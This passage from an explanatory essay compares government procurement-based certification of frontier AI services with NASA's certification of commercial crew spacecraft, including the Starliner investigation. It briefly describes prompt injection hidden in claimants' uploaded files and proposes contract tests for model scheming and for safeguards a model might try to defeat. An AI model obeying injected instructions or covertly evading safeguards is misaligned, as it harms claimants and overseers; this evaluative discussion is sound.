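# Safety certification when governments buy frontier AI services

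## What does it mean for a government to certify what it buys?

Certification is a formal decision, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Governments make such decisions about many things they pay for. NASA certifies crew capsules that private companies own, and the US Department of Defense requires a senior official to authorize software before it runs on a military network. Governments now also buy frontier AI services, which give them access to the most capable general AI models. The developer or a cloud company usually runs the model and sells access by subscription or by use. The contracts contain some safety terms, so a government can try to set standards for AI models as a customer, even without legislation.

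Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend and avoids harmful conduct they did not ask for. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, though purchasing officials also use the word to mean scoring bids.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal gives an idea of the scale. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini for Government (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025), and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). A senior official said at a conference that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the portal by late September, and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half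 a million ‘power users’*, 2026). These counts are loose, since another official gave a higher number within days (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026) and the two may have been counting different things. The official at the conference also planned to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. In the portal's first six months, by the count of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2026), users also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

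### One purchase, from requirement to termination

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant to read claim files and draft letters for its caseworkers. Claimants upload documents, and a dishonest one could hide an instruction to the model in a document, such as an order to recommend payment. The agency wants an assistant that ignores such instructions, and it can write that requirement into the purchase at several points.

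Certification begins with the requirement, the agency's own account of what it needs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 13 federal AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) and found one that began without well-defined requirements. This was Maven, a program that searches imagery for possible military targets, which officials started this way because they wanted the capability quickly. They then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they now set performance metrics for the models before they award follow-on contracts. In another case, the agency had no occasion to write a requirement because the vendor of a maintenance-tracking system added a chatbot to it.

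The agency then issues a solicitation, the document that invites bids, stating what it will demand and how it will check. The benefits agency might announce that it will test each assistant on 1,000 claim files containing hidden instructions. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose April 2025 guidance governs federal AI purchases, advises agencies to test on data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles the data in real use.

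The agency can use a safety requirement to compare bids in two ways, which Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, calls a floor and a discriminator. A floor is a condition every bidder must meet, so an assistant that obeys more than five of the 1,000 hidden instructions is rejected. A discriminator only improves a bidder's score, so an assistant that obeys two beats one that obeys four, other things being equal. Tillipman argues that the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because bidders change their behavior before anyone has announced a mandate, and that agencies can later turn it into a floor. Both require someone who can judge the bidders' answers. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise.

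The parties fix the terms when the contract is awarded, so that is when the agency can secure a right to repeat its test, notice before the vendor changes the model, and reports of incidents. It can also add a flowdown, a term that the main contractor must impose on its own suppliers. Few state buyers have done this. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, the category that includes bias testing. Michigan's unemployment agency bought a fraud-detection system under a contract with no meaningful provision for bias testing or independent audits, and the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015. Kim and Kesari think such clauses could have exposed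 the system's 93% false-positive rate, though only if the agency had used them.

While the vendor performs the contract, the agency monitors its work. OMB tells agencies to obtain an authorization to operate before they deploy an AI system and to oversee the system "consistent with contract terms", so the contract terms limit what an agency can do later. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), short of time, used an existing contract to buy a tool that helped draft disaster-mitigation plans. FEMA officials told GAO that under those terms they could not make the vendor test the tool after award.

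Finally, the agency can terminate the contract or let it lapse. Kim and Kesari propose the rule "no test, no renewal", which puts pressure on the vendor when it wants the contract renewed. Terminating mid-contract is a blunter remedy. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a vendor who terminates over a forbidden use withdraws the technology entirely, and does so after the use has happened. A buyer faces much the same difficulty once its staff depend on the service. The benefits agency could switch the assistant off after a month of bad letters, but those letters would already have been sent.

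### Attestation, test, certification and acceptance of risk

People often say a product "has been certified" when they mean one of four things. The benefits agency's assistant can serve as an example of each.

An attestation is the supplier's own signed statement that it complies. For example, a vendor might sign a letter declaring that its assistant ignores instructions hidden in uploaded documents, though nobody outside the company has checked. Tillipman notes that a US contractor can still face liability under the False Claims Act if its material statements of compliance are false. Procurement lawyers say that contractors "certify" compliance when they sign such statements, which is one source of confusion about the word.

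A test result is a measurement. Testers give the assistant the 1,000 doctored files, and it obeys four of the hidden instructions. The agency now knows the failure rate, which was not in the letter, but it has not yet decided whether that rate is low enough.

Certification requires an assessor to decide whether the assistant is fit for its stated use. The assessor compares the test result with the limit of five failures, confirms that the vendor is delivering the version the testers examined, and asks whether the doctored files resembled real ones. The assessor then certifies the assistant for drafting letters that a caseworker reads before sending. An assistant that sent its own letters would need a new decision because its use would be different.

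Acceptance of residual risk covers the failures that remain. If 500 doctored files arrive each month and the test was representative, the assistant will obey about two of them. A named senior official who knows this and answers for the agency's work signs a statement that the agency will run the assistant anyway. The official might even use a waiver, a recorded decision to proceed without meeting a particular requirement, to accept an assistant that failed the test.

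Any of the four can occur without the others. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing, so the test and the approval were separate events. Vincent reported that all three products on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5, a Pentagon grade for cloud environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. That clearance covers how the data is protected, not how the models behave. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency can designate a model as a "covered frontier model" after classified tests. Tillipman describes this designation as closer to a risk label than a seal of approval, because it marks a model as capable enough to need special handling.

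One group can assess a supplier while another approves it. Researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, recommend that outside auditors help assess whether suppliers comply with AI risk standards, because the government lacks the staff and skills. They would leave the final approval to the government.

### Contract routes for AI

A US agency cannot demand whatever it likes at these stages. Its options depend on the kind of contract it uses.

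Regulated contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that agencies most often buy AI under FAR Part 12, which covers commercial products. Part 12 limits the government's power to impose requirements beyond what is customary in the marketplace, so the starting point is the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy. The agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and often wants something in return. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that Part 12 is poorly suited to making vendors disclose information about a model's training data, its audit logs or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.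 FAR Part 15 gives agencies much more room to negotiate tailored terms, but it is slower, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

Government-wide schedules are catalogs of products whose terms the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency, has already negotiated. An agency that orders from a schedule has little authority to change those terms, so a single negotiation sets them for many buyers. By March 2026 GSA had proposed an AI clause of its own. Agencies also have limited room to negotiate when a software company adds an AI feature to a product they already license, because they would have to reopen the whole licensing deal to get terms specific to AI.

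Other transaction agreements lie outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). They are exempt from many rules on solicitation, competition and pricing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Losing bidders also have fewer ways to protest. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) says the parties start from a "blank sheet of paper". It reports that Pentagon spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon used them to buy from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million for each agreement.

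An agreement written from scratch can include strict safety terms or none. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) makes the most specific proposal for such terms. Prototype agreements would set acceptable failure rates on two kinds of evaluation. The first tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. The second tests whether the safeguards around a model would hold if it tried to defeat them. The agreement would also specify the access, time and number of tests that evaluators need. A developer would have to meet the agreed failure rates before it could win the larger production award. The Pentagon can make that award without a new competition, so developers would have a strong reason to pass.

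In the last, indirect route, a contractor builds a model into its own product and sells the product to the government. Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks this way, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Tillipman's article on military AI. The government's rights then come from its contract with Palantir, while a separate commercial agreement between Palantir and the developer may govern the model. A safety requirement reaches the developer only if a flowdown term obliges the main contractor to pass it on, or if the contractor does so because it fears liability for its own statements.

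Recent policy has narrowed the choice. Executive orders in March and April 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products where they can and to consolidate purchasing in GSA, while the Secretary of Defense made other transactions the default for programs on the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. A civilian agency is therefore likely to inherit terms that someone else negotiated. A Pentagon office can write its own terms, but there is no standard set of clauses to supply any it omits.

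### Why an AI service is an unusual purchase

Most of the federal AI contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, which remain under the vendor's control. According to Washington Technology, OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around the model. If so, the company can change what government users can do without delivering anything new.

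Vendors also change their models often. The benefits agency's certificate covered one version of the assistant, and the vendor may replace that version within months. GSA runs its own tests on leading models over time, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist, so each buyer has to find or invent its own, which most cannot do. Tillipman writes that purchasing teams typically lack the expertise, test environments and classified threat information to assess a frontier model's cyber capabilities from scratch.

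Finally, the vendor sells largely the same model to everyone. The Pentagon gets a tailored ChatGPT, but companies and private users use the same underlying model, which the developer designed and trained before any agency wrote a requirement. A government buyer can usually test such a model, restrict its use or refuse it. Changing how the developer trains it is harder, although a customer that large may have some influence. A developer that alters its model for one large buyer may also find it cheaper to sell the altered version to everyone.

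NASA and the Pentagon built their approval systems for spacecraft and software that stay unchanged long enough to be inspected. Can a government certify frontier AI in a comparable way through its purchasing terms alone, using them as standards for alignment and evaluation without legislation?

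## How does NASA certify a spacecraft it does not own?

NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and then depended on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts to the International Space Station. Through its Commercial Crew Program, it paid American companies to develop replacements. In September 2014 it awarded two fixed-price contracts, worth up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX for Crew Dragon and up to $4.2 billion to Boeing for Starliner, which later had serious trouble in flight. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any overrun. NASA's *Boeing Commercial Crew Transportation Capability Contract (CCtCap)* includes the standard firm-fixed-price clause.

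NASA owned the Shuttle, but it buys transport on the new capsules as a service from the companies that own them. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) requires a company to carry four astronauts to the station, leave the capsule attached for up to 210 days as a lifeboat, and get the crew back to Earth within 24 hours of a decision to leave early. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* (2015), each company keeps control of its drawings, specifications and numerical models. NASA does not manage the design, but it can refuse to put astronauts aboard until the company produces the evidence its contract requires.

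### A certificate for NASA's missions only

NASA (2010) worked out this approach in a 39-page requirements document, nearly four years before it awarded the contracts. It already had a procedure, NPR 8705.2, for "human rating", or certifying that a space system can safely carry people. Agency policy required human rating only for vehicles NASA developed itself. However, a separate safety policy required NASA to analyze the risk whenever it put its people aboard something it did not control, and to decide what safety steps were needed.

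NASA based the commercial requirements on NPR 8705.2 but deliberately avoided the term "human rating", which it said "implies a broader context of certification to fly any humans". The new certification would cover only missions with NASA or NASA-sponsored crew, and NASA would take no part in certifying the same capsule for private flights.

The certificate also applies only to a particular combination of spacecraft, launch vehicle, ground systems and mission systems, flying a particular "design reference mission" such as a 210-day stay at the station. A capsule certified for that mission is not automatically certified for a different mission or a different rocket.

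NASA also warned that compliance with its requirements "does not assure a safe system" and told design teams to consider the intent behind each requirement. Most requirements come with a printed rationale for this reason.

NASA was already tailoring the document into detailed requirements for station missions when Spaceflight Now reported on it in December 2010. It issued the first of these a year later as the 1100 series. CCT-REQ-1130 contains the requirements for station flights and the method for verifying each one. CCT-PLN-1120 describes the management processes that NASA expects, CCT-STD-1140 gives the criteria for judging a company's engineering standards, and CCT-STD-1150 covers the standards for operations. NASA has also moved the technical chapter of the parent procedure, NPR 8705.2, unchanged into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, and deferred its experts' many comments to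 a later revision.

### The four functions of certification

In the 2010 document, NASA divided certification into four functions: validating the requirements, verifying compliance with them, considering operating experience, and accepting the residual risk.

Validation means checking whether a requirement makes sense for the mission. For example, NASA requires that the crew be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, because this may let them survive a failure of the automatic guidance. It makes an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of ascent, where the rocket must follow a tight path or break up, and a pilot could only copy what the guidance system was already doing. The program manager and NASA's technical authorities, who are senior specialists outside the program, validate the requirements for each reference mission.

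Verification is the check that the system meets the requirement. NASA accepts four kinds of evidence: inspection of drawings and data, analysis, demonstration and test. To verify the emergency lighting, the company cuts the main power and measures how long the lights take to come on and how much light falls on each surface the crew must use. Nobody can run the docking maneuvers thousands of times in orbit, so NASA accepts a statistical analysis of simulations. When a capsule moves from one port to another, it must make contact within the docking mechanism's limits in at least 99.73% of simulated cases, with 90% confidence.

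Operating experience matters most when a company offers a vehicle that has already flown. NASA then considers the flight history and may combine or speed up reviews, though it can also require modifications. NASA continues to use operating experience after certification, studying the anomalies from each mission and updating its own risk estimate.

Finally, someone has to accept the residual risk, which includes known hazards, waivers and any requirement that the system does not meet. NASA treats this acceptance as part of certification, so a finished certificate lists the shortcomings that officials accepted.

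### How the evidence builds up

The evidence goes into a certification package, which the company and NASA extend at each design review. The 2010 NASA document set out five reviews, which a company could adapt. At the first, the package describes the system and its missions and lists any requested waivers. The second adds an initial estimate of the chance of losing the crew, a ranking of the dangers and a preliminary flight-test plan. The third, the preliminary design review, adds analyses of human error and early tests with human operators, and the fourth, the critical design review, updates them. The results of verification and flight testing are added only at the last review, before operations begin. NASA therefore sees the main dangers while the company can still change the design cheaply.

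Hazard analysis is the core of the package. Under NASA's process for the contracts, the company writes a report on each hazard, listing its possible causes, the controls against each cause and the evidence that each control works. A report on cabin fire might list electrical faults as a cause, and choice of materials and smoke detectors as controls. A NASA board reviews the reports in three phases as the design matures, and approves each one only when the company has closed every verification in it. The board also has to look for dangers that the written requirements missed, which is perhaps its most valuable job, because NASA itself warns that meeting the requirements does not assure safety.

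A common control is failure tolerance, the ability to keep working after something breaks. In 2010 NASA left the number of failures a system must tolerate to analysis, but by 2015 it required the systems that steer the capsule home to tolerate any two failures, or one if the backup has a different design. A different design helps because the same software error can crash two identical computers. A spare unit stored in a locker does not count as a backup, and neither does emergency equipment such as the launch abort system, although the company may count such equipment when it calculates the chance of losing the crew.

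Some parts, such as a capsule's pressure vessel, cannot have a backup, so NASA exempts the vessel's walls from its failure-tolerance requirement and relies on strength margins and controlled manufacturing. Software is harder to certify, and NASA conceded in 2010 that for complex software it is "very difficult to definitively prove the absence of hazardous behavior". It therefore required a way to limit the damage if critical software behaved incorrectly. It separately required that the crew be able to override high-level automation by hand, unless doing so would itself cause a catastrophe.

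A company that cannot meet a requirement asks NASA for one of three kinds of variance. An exception gives permanent relief from the requirement. A deviation gives temporary relief that the company requests during design. A waiver also gives temporary relief, but for a problem that nobody foresaw when NASA approved the baseline system. Every request must explain why the company needs relief, compare the risk with and without it, list any mitigations, and state where the relief would apply.

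For many requirements, a company may also propose its own engineering standard in place of NASA's, provided it "meets the intent" of the original. NASA's standard remains binding until a NASA board approves the substitute, and from then on NASA judges the company against it. This lets an experienced manufacturer keep methods that work, but NASA must employ people who can tell whether an unfamiliar method is as good as the familiar one.

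Flight tests come last, and NASA reserves them for questions that ground tests and analysis cannot settle. Before certification, the tests must demonstrate separation from the rocket, entry, landing, and the abort system at critical moments of flight. At least one flight must carry a NASA crew and dock with the station. According to the 2010 document, the amount of testing depends partly on how mature the system is and how much of its design NASA can examine.

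### Who sees the work and who signs

NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) separates oversight from insight. Oversight covers the items that NASA has the final power to approve, which the contract names in advance. These include the certification plan, the hazard reports and the notices in which a company declares a requirement verified. Insight is NASA's access to the company's daily work, including informal exchanges of data, so that its engineers can notice problems before they receive a formal document.

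NASA looks more closely at areas where the company's staff have little experience, where a design is new or complex, or where a part has failed before. In a low-risk area, NASA staff follow the company's work and then review what it delivers. In a high-risk area, they may run a joint analysis with the company or build their own models, which requires more detailed data. Each contract therefore names initial areas for independent checking and the data the company must supply for them.

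At NASA, each requirement has a named owner who recommends whether to accept the company's evidence. Under NASA's 2010 document, the program manager and the technical authorities endorse the whole package at each major milestone. The director of the Johnson Space Center, where the astronauts are based, endorses the risk to the crew. The agency's associate administrator then gives or refuses final approval.

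The technical authorities cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. They have their own reporting line, so a program manager under pressure to launch cannot overrule them in private. The directorate that represents the astronauts has a similar role in readiness reviews. Anyone in the program can also raise a formal dissent. The chair of the review and a representative of the dissenter's organization then present the agreed facts and both positions to higher management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. The chair may still decide to fly, but the dissent stays on the record.

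NASA certifies a design, so it must also approve each flight. At a flight readiness review, NASA checks whether the company built this particular vehicle within the approved limits, whether the mission fits the certificate, and whether the staff have the right training. The associate administrator for space operations chairs the final review. The board includes NASA's chief engineer, chief medical officer and chief safety officer, the directors of three NASA centers, and the company's manager. The chair polls every member and then decides. NASA holds another review before the crew comes home, because the capsule may have been damaged in orbit.

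During the mission, the companies have more authority. SpaceX chairs the team that makes real-time decisions for Crew Dragon, and Boeing chairs the one for Starliner. NASA sits on both teams and keeps the power to approve any risk above the level it accepted before launch.

A design change can lead NASA to recertify a spacecraft. The company must submit the change to NASA and explain why it considers the change acceptable. Under the 2010 rules, the program manager and technical authorities approve any change that affects the certification, and the Johnson director must also endorse any that alters the risk to the crew. If NASA decides that the change requires recertification, the program sends a revised package to the associate administrator. In the later plan, NASA also reserved the right to cancel a certificate if a change made the risk unacceptable.

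### Where a number like 1 in 270 comes from

The best-known requirement in the 2010 document is a limit on the loss-of-crew probability, the calculated chance that a mission kills its crew. NASA set the limit at 1 in 270 for a 210-day station mission, with separate limits of 1 in 1,000 each for ascent and entry. It expected a vehicle that met the safety requirements to be about ten times safer than the Shuttle in those two phases. The Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, one during ascent and one during entry, or about 1 in 68. The ascent and entry limits add up to 1 in 500, a little over seven times better than that record.

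The same arithmetic shows how much risk the limits leave for the months in orbit:

1/270 − 1/1,000 − 1/1,000 ≈ 0.0037 − 0.0020 = 0.0017, or about 1 in 587.

Simple subtraction is accurate enough here because the probabilities are so small. A capsule that used its full allowance for ascent and entry could therefore carry a risk of 1 in 587 for everything else, which is nearly half the total. Most of that risk comes from collisions with micrometeorites and orbital debris. Ed Mango, who then led the program, said in an interview in Boing Boing's *requirements to be a space tax* (2011) that these drive the overall figure. The heat shield may be exposed to them for 210 days, and undetected damage could kill the crew on the way home.

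No company could fly enough missions to verify such a number. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 270, it would have to fly about 800 consecutive missions without losing a crew. That would take about 400 years at two missions a year, the rate NASA requires a company to be able to sustain. NASA therefore asks for a probabilistic risk assessment, which the 1100 series calls a probabilistic safety analysis. Analysts list the sequences of events that could kill the crew, estimate the probability of each, and add the probabilities.

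A simplified example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose analysts estimate from engine tests and past launches that a rocket has a 1 in 200 chance of failing catastrophically during ascent. Suppose also that the abort system fails to save the crew in 1 of every 20 such cases. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 4,000 chance that the crew dies this way.

Backups complicate the calculation. If a spacecraft has two flight computers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during entry, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one entry in a million. But if 5% of each computer's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared software error, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the chance if failures were independent. The result depends heavily on that 5%, and the analysts may have little data to estimate it from.

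Many parts have never failed but still could. To estimate how often a new valve will fail, an analyst might start with the record of similar valves, say one failure in 1,000 uses, and add the new valve's 500 successful uses. The estimate becomes one failure in 1,500 uses, with a wide range of uncertainty. NASA requires companies to report this kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call Bayesian, and to show how much each danger contributes to the total risk.

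The limit applies to the mean of the resulting distribution. Suppose the analysts think the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200. The mean is 1 in 333, which satisfies a limit of 1 in 270 despite a 50% chance that the true risk exceeds that limit. A calculated risk is therefore most useful for comparing designs and finding the largest dangers. NASA gives a similar rationale, describing the values as a basis for deciding which safety features a design needs.

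### How the limit changed

NASA later changed both the loss-of-crew value and its meaning. The revision history in NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2015) dates the new value to March 2015, six months after NASA awarded the contracts. The 2017 revision kept the new limits.

| Loss-of-crew limit | 2010 | 2015 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 1 in 1,000 | No separate limit |
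| Entry | 1 in 1,000 | No separate limit |
| Ascent and entry together | 1 in 500 (implied) | 1 in 500 |
| Whole mission | 1 in 270 | 1 in 200, without credit for the station's safety measures |
| Left for the rest of the mission | About 1 in 587 | About 1 in 333 |

NASA's new calculation for the whole mission leaves out safety measures that the station performs, such as inspecting the capsule's heat shield for debris damage, so the change was not simply a relaxation of the limit. NASA explained that the requirement should measure the robustness of the design and that the company alone should manage it. This reason is coherent, even though a revision soon after the awards might look like a favor to the companies. A company does not control what the station's crew and cameras do, so NASA could reasonably leave those inspections out when judging the company's design.

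If the inspections account for the whole difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 270, they save about 1.3 crews in every 1,000 missions. NASA did not give a figure for the inspections' effect in the requirements, so it is unclear whether the new limit is exactly as strict as the old one.

The combined limit for ascent and entry is a clearer relaxation. Consider a vehicle with a risk of 1 in 600 during ascent and 1 in 3,000 during entry. Together these make exactly 1 in 500, so the vehicle passes the later requirement, but it fails the 2010 limit for ascent. Mango had argued against this kind of trade in the interview that Boing Boing reposted. NASA did not want a company to say that its excellent ascent excused weaker protection on the way down. (Mango gave the separate limits as 1 in 500 each. A vehicle at both limits would already exceed 1 in 270 before it spent a day in orbit, so the interview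 may have confused the separate limits with the combined one.)

The assumptions in the verification rules matter as much as the limit. If debris or a fault makes a capsule unsafe to return in, the crew can shelter on the station and wait for rescue. By 2017 nobody had finalized the rescue plans, so NASA told analysts to assume that a rescue would be 97% to 99% effective, before allowing for the risk of the rescue capsule's own return. If the true figure were 90%, the expected deaths from failed rescues would be about five times as high as at 98%. The same spacecraft can therefore pass or fail depending on what the calculation includes, so "1 in 200" alone is not enough to judge how safe the vehicle is.

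### Crew Dragon's certification

SpaceX tested Crew Dragon's escape system from a launch pad in May 2015 and flew a capsule to the station without a crew in March 2019. That capsule exploded the following month during a ground test of its abort engines. Investigators concluded that propellant had leaked past a valve and ignited a titanium part, which engineers had not expected. SpaceX replaced the valves with seals that burst open only when the system fires. Risk assessments include only the failures that people have thought of, so any earlier assessment of Crew Dragon had probably given this one little or no weight.

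In January 2020 SpaceX deliberately triggered an abort in flight, and the empty capsule escaped from its rocket. Two NASA astronauts then flew to the station on 30 May and returned on 2 August. Their flight was part of the test program and took place before NASA had fully certified the vehicle. NASA grants an interim certification before the first flight with a crew and a final one after all the flight tests.

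Shortly before that launch, Kathy Lueders, then the program's manager, put the calculated loss-of-crew probability at 1 in 276. The original limit, which the program still used as a benchmark, was 1 in 270. The estimate was about 2% below the limit, a margin almost certainly smaller than its uncertainty, so it can show that SpaceX's calculated risk met the requirement but not that the true risk did.

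NASA certified Crew Dragon, together with its Falcon 9 rocket and ground systems, on 10 November 2020. The first regular mission launched five days later with four astronauts. NASA's announcement did not list any open waivers, so the public learned that officials had accepted the residual risk but not exactly what that risk was. The announcement also called Crew Dragon the first "human-rated" commercial space system, although NASA had avoided the term "human-rated" ten years earlier.

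## Why did Starliner carry a crew before it was ready?

On 5 June 2024, Boeing launched astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on Starliner's first flight with a crew. Several thrusters shut down near the space station, and NASA later brought the capsule home empty. NASA had not yet certified Starliner for regular service, and according to Aerospace America, this test flight was meant to be the final step before certification. NASA's mistake was therefore putting a crew aboard for the test. It had known since 2019 that the thrusters might overheat, and it had overlooked another defect until shortly before launch. It had certified Crew Dragon more than three years earlier and badly wanted a second company that could carry astronauts.

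### Two flights without a crew

Boeing first flew Starliner in December 2019, with nobody aboard. The capsule had the wrong mission time, so its guidance software could not time the engine burn needed to reach the planned orbit. The capsule fired its thrusters far too much and ten of them failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026), an independent news site. Starliner had too little propellant left to reach the station. During the flight, engineers found and corrected a second software error that could have made two parts of the spacecraft collide after they separated. NASA called the flight a "high visibility close call" and planned to interview Boeing employees, from technicians to senior managers, about safety at the company.

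Boeing prepared to repeat the flight in August 2021, but 13 of 24 oxidizer valves stuck closed during the countdown. Boeing replaced the whole service module, the section behind the capsule that holds most of the thrusters. The repeat flight launched in May 2022 and reached the station, although three thrusters failed on the way.

NASA and Boeing investigated both flights. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, later wrote that these inquiries often stopped at the direct cause of a failure or accepted it as unexplained. Some got the direct cause wrong. If a valve sticks, for example, replacing it solves the immediate problem, but the new one may stick too if nobody finds out why the first one did.

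### The crewed flight

Helium pushes propellant to Starliner's thrusters. Engineers had found a helium leak before the 2024 launch, and seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds leaked during the mission, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). The most probable causes were oxidizer damage to the seal material and poorly fitting seals.

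The more dangerous failure came as Starliner approached the station. Five thrusters shut down, and for a time the spacecraft could not move forward and had only partial control over where its nose pointed. Controllers and crew recovered four of the five thrusters, and Starliner docked. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that investigators later praised the decision to continue, because backing away or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse.

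Starliner's flight software stopped using the thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside its limits, although the thrusters had not broken. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, explains that heat had partly vaporized the oxidizer on its way to the chambers, and that seals in the valves had swollen and narrowed the passage.

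NASA had planned a mission of 8 to 14 days, but Starliner stayed in space for 93 while engineers tested thrusters in orbit and on the ground. It landed without its crew in September 2024. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon the following March.

During Starliner's descent, a thruster on the crew module failed as well, perhaps because leftover propellant had corroded it. That left only one thruster to control the same axis, and the investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed anyone aboard. NASA was right to land the capsule empty, although it did not know about this danger at the time.

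### The 2026 investigation

NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 to examine the flight's technical, organizational and cultural problems. The team interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers, and finished in November. Isaacman released its 311-page report on 19 February 2026. NASA had blacked out many technical details, some at Boeing's request, so outsiders can judge the organizational findings more easily than the technical ones.

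Much of the engineering criticism concerned qualification, which means showing that a part works in the conditions it will meet in service. Tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that heat around the thrusters might exceed their qualification limits. NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without resolving it, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks", in the investigators' words. The investigators recommended tests that better represent real missions, and more frequent measurements in flight so that engineers can diagnose faults.

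The investigators also found that the propulsion system did not meet NASA's requirement to tolerate two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw had been in Boeing's design since early development, but nobody identified it until the preparations for the crewed launch. NASA's reviews of the hazard reports should have caught it years earlier.

The three root causes in the report are all organizational. NASA took a hands-off approach to the contract and learned too little about the spacecraft. Boeing did too little to make the parts work together as a system and supervised its subcontractors poorly. Managers in NASA's Commercial Crew Program put the success of the program's suppliers ahead of technical rigor.

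The schedule made all this worse. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the program was within six months of a planned launch. A redesign is hard to propose when the launch always seems close. The investigators concluded that the constant pressure had exhausted the staff and restricted efforts to reduce risk.

While Wilmore and Williams waited on the station, the meetings about their return became hostile, and several people described yelling or unprofessional behavior. One interviewee compared arguing against the managers' optimism to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that NASA had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe, as NASA's written process requires.

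The report makes 61 recommendations for technical fixes, organizational reforms and changes in culture. Following one of them, Isaacman classified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category. The losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, but Isaacman said he was not comparing Starliner to them. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) lists the criteria as at least $2 million in direct costs, the loss of a crewed craft, or an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Isaacman put the costs at about $200 million, 100 times the threshold. A recent wheels-up landing that damaged a NASA research aircraft but hurt nobody was also a Type A mishap.

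Classifying an event as a mishap matters mainly because it requires an independent investigation and puts the event in NASA's mishap records. NASA did not declare a mishap in 2024, partly to protect the program's reputation, and at first the program investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, argued that an early declaration would also have made it much clearer who had authority to decide how the crew came home.

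Boeing took no part in Isaacman's press conference. In a statement, it thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and changed its culture. It did not dispute the findings. Boeing's own investigation found problems that the company had not known about or had not resolved before the crew flew, according to Payload's *NASA agency failed Starliner astronauts*.

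### Insight and oversight in practice

Isaacman wrote that NASA's "limited-touch acquisition and management posture" had left the agency without the knowledge to certify a spacecraft with confidence. He added that NASA had applied insight and oversight inconsistently.

With insight, a NASA engineer can see the temperatures that Boeing measured in a thruster test. With oversight, NASA can refuse to approve the thruster until Boeing repeats the test at the temperatures expected in flight. A buyer needs both so that it can judge the company's evidence and the company cannot ignore its objections.

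NASA had too little of either while Boeing was designing Starliner. Boeing did part of the early work under a Space Act Agreement, NASA's version of an other transaction agreement. *NASA on Starliner*, by Zimmerman, quotes the investigators' report, which says that the agreement and related documents "prohibited" NASA teams from giving feedback during key design phases or insisting that Boeing resolve their comments. NASA could still refuse to fly the finished spacecraft, but by then refusing would have meant expensive redesign and years of delay. By contrast, NASA owns much of the design of its Space Launch System, a large rocket for Moon missions, and supervises the subcontractors more directly.

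Lack of knowledge explains only part of the failure. Closer examination would probably have revealed the flaw in the return burn sooner, but NASA already had evidence of the overheating risk before any Starliner flew and misjudged how serious it was. More data might not have changed the decision if the people weighing the data wanted the flight to go ahead.

### The pressure to have a second supplier

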